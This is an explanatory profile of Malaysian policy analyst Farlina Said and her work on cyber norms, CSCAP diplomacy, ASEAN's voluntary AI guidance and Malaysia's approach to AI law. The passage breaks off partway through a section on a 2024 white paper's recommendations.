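# Farlina Said on cyber, technology and AI governance in ASEAN

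## Who Farlina Said is and how ASEAN makes rules

Farlina Said is a policy analyst in Kuala Lumpur who works on cybersecurity, digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). She directs the cyber and technology policy programme at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a think tank. Much of her writing is about Malaysia's position as a mid-sized country that depends heavily on American and Chinese technology. Malaysia makes some of its digital rules itself and works out others with its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional body of eleven states that decides by consensus.

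### From security analyst to programme director

Farlina Said took a master's degree in strategic studies, with a certificate in terrorism studies, at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, according to Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's speaker biography, *Farlina Said*. She began at ISIS Malaysia in the foreign policy and security studies programme, where she worked on cyberspace, radicalisation and Malaysia's relations with Korea. In 2018 and 2019 she sat on an expert council on violent extremism.

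Singapore International Cyber Week's conference biography, *Moderator*, describes Farlina Said as a senior analyst at the institute "since 2015". She must have joined that year and become a senior analyst later, because ISIS Malaysia (2021) still listed her as an analyst at an August 2021 event. She later became a fellow in a separate cyber and technology policy programme, and was also its team lead, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Farlina Said*. By August 2025 she was director, according to a news story that ISIS Malaysia (2025) reposted on its site.

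One recent source conflicts with this. The author note in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), edited by Karthik Nachiappan, lists her as a senior analyst in the old security programme. The same note later calls her a former analyst in that programme, so it is probably an old biography that was only partly updated.

### ISIS Malaysia and unofficial diplomacy

ISIS Malaysia was established on 8 April 1983 and describes itself as an autonomous research organisation. Elsewhere it says it has a mandate "to advance Malaysia's strategic interests". The two descriptions are compatible. As the mandate suggests, its staff tend to ask what an arrangement would do for Malaysia before they ask whether it is the best one in general.

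Besides publishing, the institute takes part in Track Two diplomacy, which consists of talks among scholars and former officials outside formal negotiations (Track One). When serving officials join, the talks are called Track 1.5. Participants in these unofficial talks speak for themselves, so they can suggest an idea or admit a weakness without committing a government to anything.

The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) is one of the older channels of this kind. Eleven research institutes founded it in Kuala Lumpur in 1993, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP)*, and its members now include institutes from the United States, China, Russia and both Koreas. ISIS Malaysia runs the Malaysian committee. CSCAP does most of its work in study groups. According to CSCAP's *Study Groups*, a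 group generally meets twice a year, reports on each meeting, and at the end of its term writes a memorandum of practical recommendations for officials to consider. These memoranda go mainly to the ASEAN Regional Forum, where foreign ministry and defence officials from across the Asia-Pacific discuss security.

Farlina Said chaired CSCAP's study group on international law and cyberspace from 2018 to 2021, according to several of her biographies. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada more precisely credits her with the "Malaysian-leg" of the group. RSIS's *CSCAP Study Group Meeting on International Law and Cyberspace* (2019), an account of the first meeting, reports that the Singaporean, Malaysian and Japanese committees chaired the group together, so she was most likely the Malaysian co-chair. The first meeting took place in Singapore on 26 and 27 February 2019, so 2018 can only refer to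 the preparations.

CSCAP chose those three committees because Singapore, Malaysia and Japan also co-chaired the Regional Forum's official meeting on the security of information and communications technology. Each co-chair of the unofficial group therefore had an obvious counterpart in government. Just over twenty people attended the first session and discussed why international law matters in cyberspace, how it affects ASEAN's members, and the obstacles to applying it.

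The result, CSCAP's *Memorandum No. 34* (2022), draws cautious conclusions about the law but makes bolder proposals. The group found that domestic law can deal with many cyber incidents, since breaking into a computer is already a crime in most places. But it found no binding agreement among states on how international law governs cyber operations, and most governments with a CSCAP committee had not published a position on the contested concepts. Even basic definitions were unsettled, including what counts as a cyberattack and whether data is legally an "object".

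The group then recommended starting with critical infrastructure, such as the ASEAN power grid and the fibre-optic cables that several countries share. It suggested that officials say "breach" instead of "cyber attack". The milder word lets governments agree to protect a power grid before they agree on what an attack is.

The group proposed using an operation's scale and effects to judge whether it is a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. Its examples of non-physical effects were significant economic loss, a widespread power cut, an attack on critical infrastructure and the removal of data. The list is broad, and a government that accepted it would concede that deleting data might, in a serious enough case, count as force.

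The Russian committee objected to the term "rules-based cyberspace" and wanted "open, secure and stable ICT environment" instead. It also wanted to replace "cyberspace" with "information space", a broader term that can cover what people say online as well as the networks that carry it. CSCAP kept its wording and printed the objections in footnotes. In an official communiqué, the delegates would have had to bargain over each phrase until everyone accepted it.

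The memorandum is a collective text and does not name her, so it is evidence of the process she helped to run but weak evidence of her own opinions. Its influence is also hard to trace, because CSCAP submits recommendations that officials are free to ignore. Gordon Kang and Kwa Chong Guan (2025), in *Revitalising ASEAN Diplomacy*, defend Track Two but accept that it cannot replace political decisions. They argue that it works only when the organisers set clear objectives and feed the findings into official channels. The study group was well designed by that standard, but this does not show that it changed policy.

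One of her biographies describes CSCAP as Track 1.5, but CSCAP calls itself Track Two. The labels are easy to confuse because officials attend CSCAP meetings, though CSCAP specifies that they come "in their private capacities".

She also worked as a facilitator for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, on a training programme about the UN cyber norms. These are eleven voluntary rules for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. ASPI's flyer, *Responsible state behaviour in cyberspace* (2020), lists three regional workshops and five national training sessions in a draft calendar, beginning in Kuala Lumpur in June 2019. The organisers wanted officials from national cybersecurity agencies to attend alongside people from think tanks, including local members of CSCAP. The British and Australian foreign ministries were partners, and the sessions contributed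 to ASPI's handbook, *The UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace*, which includes examples of good practice from the region.

The work ran in the opposite direction from CSCAP's. ASEAN ministers had already accepted the norms in principle in 2018, and the trainers were helping civil servants put them into practice.

### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN normally makes decisions by consensus rather than majority vote. Every member must accept a proposal before it goes forward, so any one government can block or weaken it. Members also follow a principle of non-interference in one another's affairs. These habits suit a group whose political systems differ widely. Vietnam and Laos are one-party states, Brunei is a monarchy without an elected legislature, Indonesia and the Philippines hold competitive elections, and the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021.

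The economic gaps are just as wide. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, in a chapter of Nachiappan's volume, puts ASEAN's digital economy at about US$305 billion in 2025, with the six biggest economies accounting for nearly 98 per cent. The Lowy Institute places Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at the initial stages of AI development and deployment, while Singapore already offers companies a toolkit for testing their AI systems.

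This process usually produces soft law, meaning guides, declarations and principles that states agree to follow but that do not bind them legally. Consensus is a way of deciding and does not itself require soft law, so the eleven governments could use it to adopt a binding treaty if all of them wanted one. On AI they have so far preferred a voluntary guide, issued in 2024 and expanded in 2025.

Enriquez gives three reasons for preferring voluntary guidance. It is easier to revise as the technology changes. It leaves room for members with very different infrastructure and talent. A binding rule would also be hard to implement properly if some members lacked the means to enforce it.

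The argument from speed seems the weakest of these. A binding law can set the principle and leave the detail to guidelines that officials update, and Farlina Said's chapter in the same volume describes Malaysia doing roughly that domestically. The argument from enforcement is harder to answer. A regional AI law would need regulators, technical staff and courts able to handle the cases, and several members are far from having them.

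Soft law has let ASEAN act early on subjects where a treaty would have taken years or never been agreed. In 2018 ASEAN became the first regional organisation to subscribe in principle to the UN cyber norms. In *After the Checklist* (2026), Gatra Priyandita judges that it has since progressed faster than many expected of a body built on consensus and non-interference. Soft law also lets members avoid choosing a single foreign model. Enriquez describes ASEAN as borrowing selectively, without adopting Europe's comprehensive regulation, Washington's current dislike of regulation or China's emphasis on state security.

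Under this method, ASEAN cannot compel its members. It cannot fine a member that ignores a guide, and it has no easy way even to say publicly that a particular member has done so. Kang and Kwa observe that outcomes have tended towards the lowest common denominator. Their hardest case is Myanmar, where the Five-Point Consensus, ASEAN's agreed plan for the crisis, has failed to change the army's behaviour.

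Requiring consensus also makes texts less precise. The CSCAP study group observed this at the United Nations, where government experts could agree on cyber norms only in loose language. A later round of expert talks, in 2016 and 2017, went into the specifics of international law and ended without agreement. ASEAN faces the same trade-off whenever it drafts a text, because each of its eleven members is more likely to refuse to sign if the text spells out exactly what governments should do.

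Critics disagree about how much it matters that ASEAN's approach to AI is voluntary. The Lowy Institute's commentary treats the approach as possibly a stopgap, useful while poorer members build capacity. It warns that the region could fragment, with some members drifting towards European rules and others towards American or Chinese ones, and proposes a regional review mechanism to check that members apply the principles consistently. Enriquez is more sympathetic to soft law but also wants regular evaluation of what members have done, and concedes that national ambitions can easily override regional goals. Both proposals rely on comparison and embarrassment, and a body that works by consensus can apply little more pressure than that to its members.

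Farlina Said's 2026 chapter considers regional rules from Malaysia's perspective. Malaysia hopes to become a digital hub for ASEAN, she writes, and therefore has an economic interest in rules that match across borders. Governments also have to negotiate with technology companies over the safety of users, and she sees working with "like-minded countries" as a way they could strengthen their position. The phrase does not specify which countries. Such a group could be smaller than ASEAN or include countries outside it, and it would not have to wait for the most reluctant of ASEAN's eleven governments.

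### What she has published

Her work consists of newspaper and web commentary, which is the largest part, longer papers, and remarks to journalists. An early dated piece, *Bolstering Defence in Cyberspace*, appeared in the *New Straits Times*, a Malaysian daily, on 2 February 2016. ISIS Malaysia's list of her work leaves most items undated, but their subjects indicate a rough order. In the first years she wrote about extremist messaging, terrorism and North Korea as well as cybersecurity. In one longer paper from this period, she argued that Malaysia could use cyber capability to act as a middle power, a state with some influence but without a great power's resources. In 2019 she wrote about the American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei.

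The pandemic moved her towards domestic questions. She wrote with colleagues about digital surveillance and digital trade, and alone about false health information, including in a December 2020 article on Stratsea. Around the same time, she began writing about sovereignty over technology and data. She later covered semiconductors, social media regulation and AI, and one of her longer pieces is a 2024 white paper on AI governance in Malaysia. Her eight-page chapter in the June 2026 volume, "Malaysia's AI Journey", covers industrial policy, regulation, skills and dependence on foreign suppliers.

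On some subjects, her views are recorded mostly in press quotations. In August 2025 Free Malaysia Today quoted her in a story about aligning ASEAN's cybercrime laws, and another reporter quoted her on digital cooperation between ASEAN and South Korea. Her recent remarks on online safety also appear as press quotations, as in VietnamPlus' *Experts call for Malaysia’s stronger online risk governance*. A quotation of a sentence or two shows which side of a question she leans towards but seldom includes her reasons, and the reporter chose which sentence to keep. Military AI appears in only one clause of the 2026 chapter, about Malaysia's support for a 2024 summit on the subject.

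It can be hard to tell which of this material Farlina Said wrote. ISIS Malaysia's list puts "By: Farlina Said" above some articles that journalists wrote and in which she is only a source. One of them, "Is our data truly safe?", is by Jotham Lim. The same page also lists work by her colleagues. Farah Nabilah wrote the pieces on gig workers and on amendments to Malaysia's data protection law, and Samantha Khoo wrote on holding social media platforms to account. Fulcrum's *Farlina Said* confirms that Farlina Said and Farah Nabilah wrote an article on ASEAN's digital economy together.

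Some of her work has had corporate partners. She has run discussions of AI governance with support from Microsoft and MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government digital agency, and one of her papers on data sovereignty came out of a project that involved MyDIGITAL and Huawei's Malaysian company. These partnerships are relevant because she writes about dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, and firms from both countries have had a part in her programme's work. Since both countries are represented, it is hard to argue that she simply favours one. That balance is less reassuring on questions where Microsoft and Huawei want the same thing, such as how strictly Malaysia should regulate foreign technology companies.

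## Regional rules for cyberspace and AI

ASEAN took up cyberspace several years before AI. Its first cyber rules came from the United Nations, where governments endorsed them in 2015, and since 2018 ASEAN has been working out how its members should apply them. ASEAN wrote its own AI guidance, starting in 2024. Farlina Said has commented on both. She is mostly interested in the practical question of whether neighbouring countries' laws, definitions and reporting habits are compatible enough for a regional agreement to have any effect.

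### The UN framework and ASEAN's checklist

RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) lists the four parts of the UN framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace: norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. The norms are the eleven voluntary rules that ASPI's workshops taught. States accept that existing international law applies to what they do online but disagree about how. Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of misunderstanding in a crisis, for example through a directory of whom to call in each capital. Capacity-building means training and technical help for states that lack the staff or equipment to carry out the other three.

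Some of the norms call for restraint, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure, while others call for work at home, such as securing supply chains and reporting software vulnerabilities. Pawlak (2026) argues in *A UN Effect?* that agreeing on norms does little for security by itself, and that the effect depends on what governments then do with them. The CSCAP memorandum from the study group that Farlina Said co-chaired states that the recommendations of the UN expert groups "are not sources of international law".

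ASEAN has gone further with the norms than with the law. Tan and Ang (2022), in *ASEAN Ambiguity on International Law and Norms for Cyberspace*, observe that ASEAN has affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace without spelling out how. The ministers accepted the norms in principle in 2018, which led to a working committee on implementation co-chaired by Malaysia and Singapore, according to ASEAN's draft cybersecurity strategy for 2021–2025. In October 2024 the two countries' cybersecurity agencies introduced a Norms Implementation Checklist, which lists steps for putting the norms into practice. RSIS's *How ASEAN's Cybersecurity Push Could Protect People and Economies* reports that a regional computer emergency response team opened its headquarters in Singapore the same month, with Malaysia as its first overall coordinator.

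ASEAN took six years to move from accepting the norms to agreeing on a checklist of practical steps, which are still voluntary. *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* (2025), a commentary on ASPI's website The Strategist, welcomes the checklist but argues that the hard part lies with the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, which are acquiring cyber tools, dislike discussing them and tend to regard norms as constraints. If that is right, the checklist will probably do more for the norms on protection than for those on restraint, because a government can show that it has secured its power stations without revealing anything about its own hacking.

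Some evidence suggests a gap between what governments accept at the UN and what they do at home. ASPI and the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, studied seven Indo-Pacific countries, including Cambodia and Indonesia. The Strategist's *To regulate cyber behaviour, listen to Indo-Pacific voices* reports that the governments formally acknowledged the norms but that their domestic policies were inconsistent. Only two of the seven countries belong to ASEAN, so the study is weak evidence about the region as a whole.

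### Critical infrastructure as an illustration

The UN norm that Pawlak lists as Norm G calls on each government to protect its own critical infrastructure, which could cover, for example, a hospital's computer network in Malaysia. The norm does not specify which services count or who has to protect them. ASEAN's checklist gives particular attention to infrastructure, but each government still has to name the sectors, put someone in charge of each one and tell the operators what to do.

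Farlina Said describes the Malaysian arrangement in her chapter for *Advancing Cyber Resiliency and Capacity in Southeast Asia* (2024), edited by Mark Bryan Manantan. Malaysia's cybersecurity strategy for 2020–2024 names eleven critical sectors, including energy, water, agriculture and trade. The Ministry of Health leads another of them, health services. If an incident becomes a crisis, the sector lead reports it to a national coordination centre under the National Cyber Security Agency. When she wrote the chapter, Malaysia had no general law that placed duties on the operators. Parliament passed one, the Cyber Security Act, later in 2024.

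Malaysia named its first ten critical sectors in a 2006 policy, nine years before the UN norm and eighteen before the checklist, so neither can explain why it started naming them. The norm and the checklist give Malaysia and its neighbours a common description of what each should be doing, which is most useful to a member that has not yet listed its critical sectors. They may also help with submarine cables and power links, since no single country's law covers an entire shared cable.

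### Cyber diplomacy in a worse climate

The same chapter contains her fullest account of Malaysia's diplomacy on these questions. In 2018 the UN faced competing proposals to continue its small groups of government experts or to set up an Open-Ended Working Group that every member state could join. Malaysia supported both. She presents this as a balanced approach meant to keep discussions moving. It also spared Malaysia from choosing between the sponsors, and it worked because the UN ran both processes.

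Her main regional example is a directory of cyber contacts that Malaysia and Australia helped to establish in the ASEAN Regional Forum. In 2015 the two governments ran a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident. It exposed gaps in how states would communicate, and one recommendation was that each state have a dedicated contact point for crises. She attributes the success to "opportunity and time", since the exercise took place before the major powers' rivalry intensified. She writes that in the current mood, solid cooperation among all ASEAN members and their outside partners "might be too farfetched".

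The checklist that ASEAN released seven months later is some evidence against this pessimistic judgement. But only ASEAN's own members had to agree to the checklist. Her doubts apply more strongly to the Regional Forum, which also includes the United States, China and Russia.

She also worries about staffing. Malaysia has only a few people who can negotiate on cyber issues, and its participation suffers when they are unavailable. Participants in the consultation behind the chapter made a similar complaint about the foreign ministry. The shortage matters more as the talks become permanent. The working group finished in July 2025, and speakers at a Diplo Foundation (2025) webinar that September expected a standing UN mechanism to begin in March 2026.

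### Laws that do not fit together

Much of her regional work concerns differences between national laws. In July 2024 she and her colleague Farah Nabilah wrote *Advancing ASEAN's Digital Economy*, about the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a binding trade agreement then under negotiation. The agreement covers nine areas, including digital trade, cybersecurity and the movement of data across borders. *Advancing ASEAN's Digital Economy* explains that the agreement would open markets by bringing rules closer together, within the region and with the rest of the world, whereas a conventional trade deal does so by cutting tariffs. Said and Nabilah (2024) cite an expectation that successful implementation would raise the regional digital economy to US$2 trillion by 2030.

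Said and Nabilah list obstacles including licensing requirements, government procurement policies, tax laws and rules that force companies to keep data inside a country. Brunei's draft data protection law, for instance, did not make clear whether data held in cloud services had to stay in the country, which a company planning to serve Brunei from a data centre in Malaysia would have needed to know. Cambodia's draft cybersecurity law, by contrast, resembled the bill that Malaysia had just passed. Said and Nabilah suggest that years of regional discussion may have given members a head start, though they do not trace the Cambodian text to any meeting.

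Their first recommendation is to raise minimum cybersecurity standards across all sectors. They argue that ASEAN's existing baselines concentrate on protecting systems and neglect both recovery and the anticipation of attacks. The criticism is persuasive, but their two pieces of evidence support different conclusions. In 2023, data-centre disruptions at the banks DBS and Citibank affected 2.5 million payments even though both had disaster recovery plans. This supports paying more attention to recovery, but it also suggests that requiring companies to have a plan would not be enough. They also cite an IBM estimate that measures such as software patching and multi-factor authentication could have mitigated 85 per cent of attacks on critical sectors. Those are ordinary protective measures, so the estimate supports properly implementing the kind of protection the baselines already emphasise.

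The second recommendation concerns intellectual property. Copyright law typically treats computer code as a literary work, while an algorithm may not qualify for a patent unless it solves a particular problem. Generative AI also raises the question of whether developers may train on authors' work without permission. Said and Nabilah propose that governments discuss oversight of training data, or even a licensing regime. They don't say who would run the regime or how a small ASEAN member would enforce it against a foreign developer.

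The agreement itself has moved slowly. In June 2026 the introduction to Nachiappan's volume still described its finalisation as expected.

### Her comments in 2025

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, and reporters asked Farlina Said about regional cybersecurity several times that year. Her most specific remarks are in *Stronger cybersecurity key to unlocking ASEAN's digital potential, experts say* (2025), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a forum on 1 August. She said that harmonisation "goes beyond cybercrime laws" and should include legal policies that let ASEAN states share information. Governments would have to decide what types of information were useful, how to collate them and what "clearinghouse mechanisms" they needed, meaning a central point that receives reports and passes them on. She also wanted ASEAN to be realistic and fast-track the goals most likely to produce results.

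*Strengthening ASEAN Cybersecurity*, published by ERIA, an economic research institute in Jakarta, finds that ASEAN's main coordinating committee meets annually, which leaves a gap in real-time response. It also finds that member states define a cyber incident differently and that words such as "crisis" have no consistent meaning across the region. A clearinghouse would therefore receive reports that it could not easily compare. At the same forum, Selvakumar Manickam, a cybersecurity researcher at Universiti Sains Malaysia, said that national agencies already hold on to their own data and that the problem grows at the regional level.

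Her 2024 chapter gives a reason to think that Malaysia, too, would have had incomplete information to share. The country's emergency response team recorded 10,722 incidents in 2019 but only 5,480 in 2023 up to November, while private security firms reported sharp increases over roughly the same period. She suggests that organisations may be under-reporting, and notes that Malaysia then required only the financial sector to report data breaches. The true trend is uncertain because security companies have a commercial interest in alarming figures, but it would be surprising if attacks had halved while more of the economy moved online.

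Later that month, Free Malaysia Today (2025) quoted her in a story about closing gaps between ASEAN's cybercrime laws. Police officials and lawyers made most of the story's calls for legal alignment and faster exchange of intelligence. An Interpol legal counsel complained about inconsistent rules on evidence and on how long companies must keep data. She spoke instead about technology, saying that 5G networks, internet-connected devices and operational technology (the systems that control machinery in factories and utilities) face similar challenges. She said each needs specific protection practices and staff who keep up with current methods.

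She was fairly optimistic about the region's response. She said ASEAN was drafting documents to raise minimum standards, including a cybersecurity strategy for 2026–2030 and a Kuala Lumpur declaration on the safe use of social media, and that ASEAN countries usually do fairly well in the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index. The reporter noted that five members had reached the index's top tier in 2024. The other five members at the time were below it, and a regional network is only as useful as the weaker members' ability to take part. ASEAN (2026) has since published the strategy, dated April 2026, with its Network Security Action Council as the author.

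In *Digital Policy Alignment Crucial To Unlock Next Phase Of ASEAN-S. Korea Growth*, Rashid (2025) quotes her as saying that ASEAN and South Korea "may not differ greatly in principles" but do differ in practice and definition. She proposed cooperation against scams and on protecting critical infrastructure, with joint training so that smaller economies could take part. ISIS Malaysia's repost of the interview is dated 22 August, but her comments came in October 2025. The news agency Bernama datelined the interview 22 October, and the article refers to a summit on 26–28 October as "next week".

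She also suggested that South Korea's AI Act could serve as a reference point because it defines "high-impact AI". This idea is more useful than the general call for alignment. ASEAN's guidance, unlike South Korea's law, is not binding, but it could still use the same definition. If eleven governments agreed on which systems need most care, a company would not have to classify its product again in each market.

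### The ASEAN AI Guide and the Roadmap

ASEAN's AI guidance started at a more general level. The first edition of the ASEAN AI Guide, from 2024, is for organisations in the region that develop or use AI. Enriquez, in Nachiappan's volume, lists the seven principles it is based on: AI systems should be explainable, fair, secure, reliable and human-centred, they should protect personal data, and someone should be accountable for what they do.

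Few governments or companies would object to these principles, but they are hard to apply. A bank that accepts the fairness principle and uses AI to assess loans would still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference in approval rates is acceptable. The guide recommends internal oversight, management standards and consultation with the people affected, but leaves such decisions to the organisation. There is no equivalent guide for military AI.

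The 2025 expansion covers generative AI, with recommendations on biased responses, deepfakes, intellectual property and content provenance (establishing where a text or image came from). Enriquez notes that this edition is also aimed more explicitly at national policy. This matters because a guide for companies gives governments little to do. The intellectual property recommendations take up the concern Said and Nabilah raised some months earlier, although a voluntary guide cannot create the licensing regime they suggested.

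ASEAN then adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, which sets out short-, medium- and long-term steps. It covers assessments of national readiness, skills, inclusion, risk and regional collaboration. The roadmap does roughly for AI what the checklist does for the cyber norms. It also allows members to govern AI "in a way that fits each country's specific needs and priorities". Because this wording is flexible, every member can easily sign, but it is hard to show that a particular member has fallen short.

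### ASEAN AI Safe and Malaysia's interest in it

ASEAN leaders established the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, in an October 2025 declaration, with a secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur. Two months earlier, the ASEAN secretariat's digital economy division had said the network would facilitate AI safety research, promote responsible AI development and use in government and business, and encourage members to harmonise their approaches, according to Free Malaysia Today. None of these tasks involves authority over companies or governments.

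In her 2026 chapter, Farlina Said briefly discusses Malaysia's motives, which she considers partly commercial. She writes that Malaysia championed the network partly because it wanted to be a regional digital hub. She gives the same explanation for its support of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international AI principles that began with the G7. This is plausible, because a company that serves several countries from Malaysia saves money if they all accept the same safety documents, and the host of the secretariat gets an early say in what those documents contain.

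She doesn't claim that commerce is Malaysia's only motive, and she gives no evidence from inside the government that it is one. If she is right, Malaysia should be most enthusiastic about common standards that make trade easier and less enthusiastic about safety measures that would discourage investors. Her chapter doesn't discuss that conflict. Her ISIS Malaysia colleague Samantha Khoo argues more fully for the country's role in "How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe".

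The network's progress by late 2026 is hard to judge. Farlina Said's June 2026 chapter mentions Malaysia's support for it but describes no completed work. ASEAN's chair also changes every year, and the next chair, Singapore, has its own priorities. It plans to promote shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders for the region's firms, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Easier data flows would serve both Malaysia's and Singapore's ambitions as hubs. Malaysia has kept pressing for AI safeguards through other channels. At a meeting in Manila in November 2026, it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

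### Whether voluntary rules are enough

Voluntary rules work only where governments choose to carry them out. Enriquez suggests that ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance could keep national progress in line with regional aims. The Strategist's commentary also proposes a "maturity" model for cyberspace that would measure each country's progress in carrying out the norms.

A defender of soft law can reply that ASEAN could not reach an effective binding agreement on AI. The members with the least capacity would have good reason to block it, and the likely result would be no agreement or one so weak that its legal force hardly mattered.

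ASEAN's members are negotiating binding rules on digital matters, including cybersecurity and data, in the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, so it is too strong to say that they cannot agree on such rules. They are probably willing to negotiate because each government can expect better access to its neighbours' markets in return for changing its own laws, whereas an AI safety treaty would impose burdens now for benefits that are harder to see. Members might agree to a narrow obligation with a clear benefit, such as a common definition of a serious incident and a duty to tell affected neighbours about one. This would fit Farlina Said's advice to pick a few goals and move quickly on them.

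A smaller group of states could also get around the consensus problem by acting first, and her 2026 suggestion of working with "like-minded countries" tends toward this approach. The CSCAP memorandum warned that international law would fragment if a closed group of states took the lead in deciding what counts as a use of force in cyberspace. The two positions are compatible because the memorandum concerned a legal threshold that applies to every state, while she was writing about bargaining with technology companies. If five governments jointly demand better safety measures from a social media platform, they do not change the law for the other six, which can join later if the demand succeeds.

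## How Malaysia governs AI and online harm

Malaysia can pass binding laws more easily than ASEAN can, but so far it has governed AI mostly through voluntary guidance, as ASEAN does. Farlina Said's fullest account of the subject is a 2024 white paper written with Farah Nabilah, in which they advised the government not to rush into an AI law. By late 2026, the government was drafting one.

### Laws first, details later

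In her 2026 chapter in Nachiappan's volume, Farlina Said writes that Malaysia's statutes define offences and give particular agencies the power to investigate them, while guidelines, industry codes and appointed committees set the detailed practice. This arrangement suits a government that wants to regulate technology without discouraging investors.

The Personal Data Protection Act 2010 sets seven general principles for handling personal data. A separate code of practice explains what those principles require of companies that hold communications licences, such as phone companies.

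The Computer Crimes Act 1997 covers computer misuse. The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 lets a commission regulate network and service operators. But Said and Nabilah (2024) point out in *Future of Malaysia's AI governance* that Parliament wrote it to manage the privatisation of telecommunications, not to deal with online harm. The National Cyber Security Agency enforces the Cyber Security Act 2024 in critical sectors. Parliament also passed the Online Safety Act in 2024, and an appointed committee can propose guidelines under it.

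These laws apply when someone uses AI to commit a familiar offence, such as breaking into a computer, even though none of them is an AI law. They work less well when AI makes it unclear who is responsible. The white paper's example is the Road Transport Act 1987, which covers responsibility and insurance for road accidents but leaves gaps in liability when a self-driving car kills someone.

### The AI guidelines and NAIO

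Malaysia wrote guidance on AI before it wrote a law. The science ministry's AI roadmap for 2021–2025 set out seven principles, including reliability, accountability and human well-being. In September 2024, the ministry expanded on them in the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* (2026) objects that Malaysia's earlier guidance "never made anyone legally responsible for anything".

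The guidelines also refer to the Rukun Negara, Malaysia's 1970 declaration of national principles. Farlina Said lists the supremacy of the constitution, the rule of law, courtesy, morality and human dignity among the considerations they draw on. These give the guidelines a local basis but are hard to turn into instructions. Courtesy might be a reason to stop a chatbot from insulting someone's religion, but it doesn't help a welfare department decide whether software may reject an application without human review.

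The National AI Office (NAIO), launched in 2024 under the Ministry of Digital, coordinates AI policy across ministries. It has set up working groups on AI security, governance frameworks and legislation. The legislation group matters most for the division of labour Farlina Said describes, because it could produce the missing statute. She writes that establishing an effective framework for AI "has proved challenging".

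### What she said in 2023

Farlina Said told the *Malay Mail*, a Malaysian news site, in April 2023 that Malaysia had no specific AI law but could use existing ones as a foundation (Ayamany, 2023). She named the data protection law, the Penal Code, two laws protecting children, copyright and consumer law, and the Sedition Act 1948, which governments have used against their critics. The article does not quote her on what the Sedition Act would mean for AI-generated speech.

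She wanted the communications and digital ministry (then a single ministry), the National Cyber Security Agency and the science ministry to lead, with input from industry and non-governmental organisations. She said it was unclear how far the AI roadmap had progressed on standards and policies. In her quoted remarks, she didn't say whether Malaysia should pass an AI law. Derek John Fernandez, a lawyer and member of the communications commission, told the same reporter that the government would have to regulate.

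### The 2024 white paper

In the white paper, Said and Nabilah argue that how Malaysia should govern AI depends partly on whether it mainly uses AI or produces it. They cite a 2024 study in which the market research firm IDC classed Malaysia as an "AI explorer", two stages below the "AI innovator" the country hopes to become.

The paper compares other countries' policies, reviews Malaysia's experience with cybersecurity and data protection, and reports on a workshop held on 27 June 2024. MyDIGITAL and ISIS Malaysia organised the workshop with support from Microsoft. The 39 participants came from government, universities, companies and civil society. They split into three groups and voted on problems and solutions.

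| Group | Problem with most votes | Solution with most votes |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Fragmented communication (5) | A data governance and ethics centre (7) |
| Law | Accountability for AI decisions (6) | Standardised, high-quality transparency (6) |
| Ecosystem | AI safety suited to local conditions (7) | Programmes on awareness, safety and skills (9) |

In the law group, "new hard law" received no votes, and the white paper concludes that a new legal framework was not the participants' main concern. That is a fair reading, but very few votes were cast. The same group ranked accountability as its biggest problem, and it is hard to hold a company accountable if it has no legal duty. The vote suggests that participants did not want to start with a statute, though they may still have thought Malaysia needed one.

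The paper treats the choice between soft and hard law as a matter of timing, with a transition between them. A government can also organise its rules around risks, principles, sectors or a mix of these. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, from unacceptable to minimal. Singapore and Australia rely on voluntary principles. The United States tends to let existing regulators handle AI in their own industries.

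Said and Nabilah advise Malaysia to strengthen its AI sector and study the harms before it legislates. They support this advice with a history of AI policy since 2016. Countries such as China, Japan and Britain first built up industry, research and data, then wrote ethical principles, and turned to regulation only around 2022. The EU took about six years to get from an expert group to its AI Act.

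The history is a weaker guide than it seems. Governments may have regulated late because the technology that worried them, first convincing deepfakes and then ChatGPT, arrived late. A country that mostly uses foreign AI can also be harmed by it long before it has an AI industry of its own.

Their evidence from European data protection law, research finding that compliance costs favoured large firms over small ones, is similarly limited. It is a good reason to give small firms lighter duties, but it doesn't show that large firms should have none.

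Malaysia's own history supports them better. The government began protecting critical infrastructure by building trust with operators, so that they would share information about incidents. It imposed a security standard in 2010, further defined operators' responsibilities in 2013 and passed a general law only in 2024. Operators that trust a regulator are more likely to tell it what went wrong, and an AI regulator will need the same information. The drawback is that this approach took more than a decade to produce a general law.

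### Its four recommendations

The first recommendation is not to pursue hard regulation "in haste". The government should look for gaps in existing laws, strengthen those laws where the risk is serious, and identify the harms that need a new law. Any legal framework for AI accountability should cover the government too. The data protection law exempts the government, so it might not prevent bias in a government algorithm. The paper gives the example of an Australian system, introduced in 2015, that wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people as debtors. Malaysia's public sector already uses AI for sensitive work, including a tool that helps courts in Sabah and Sarawak with sentencing.

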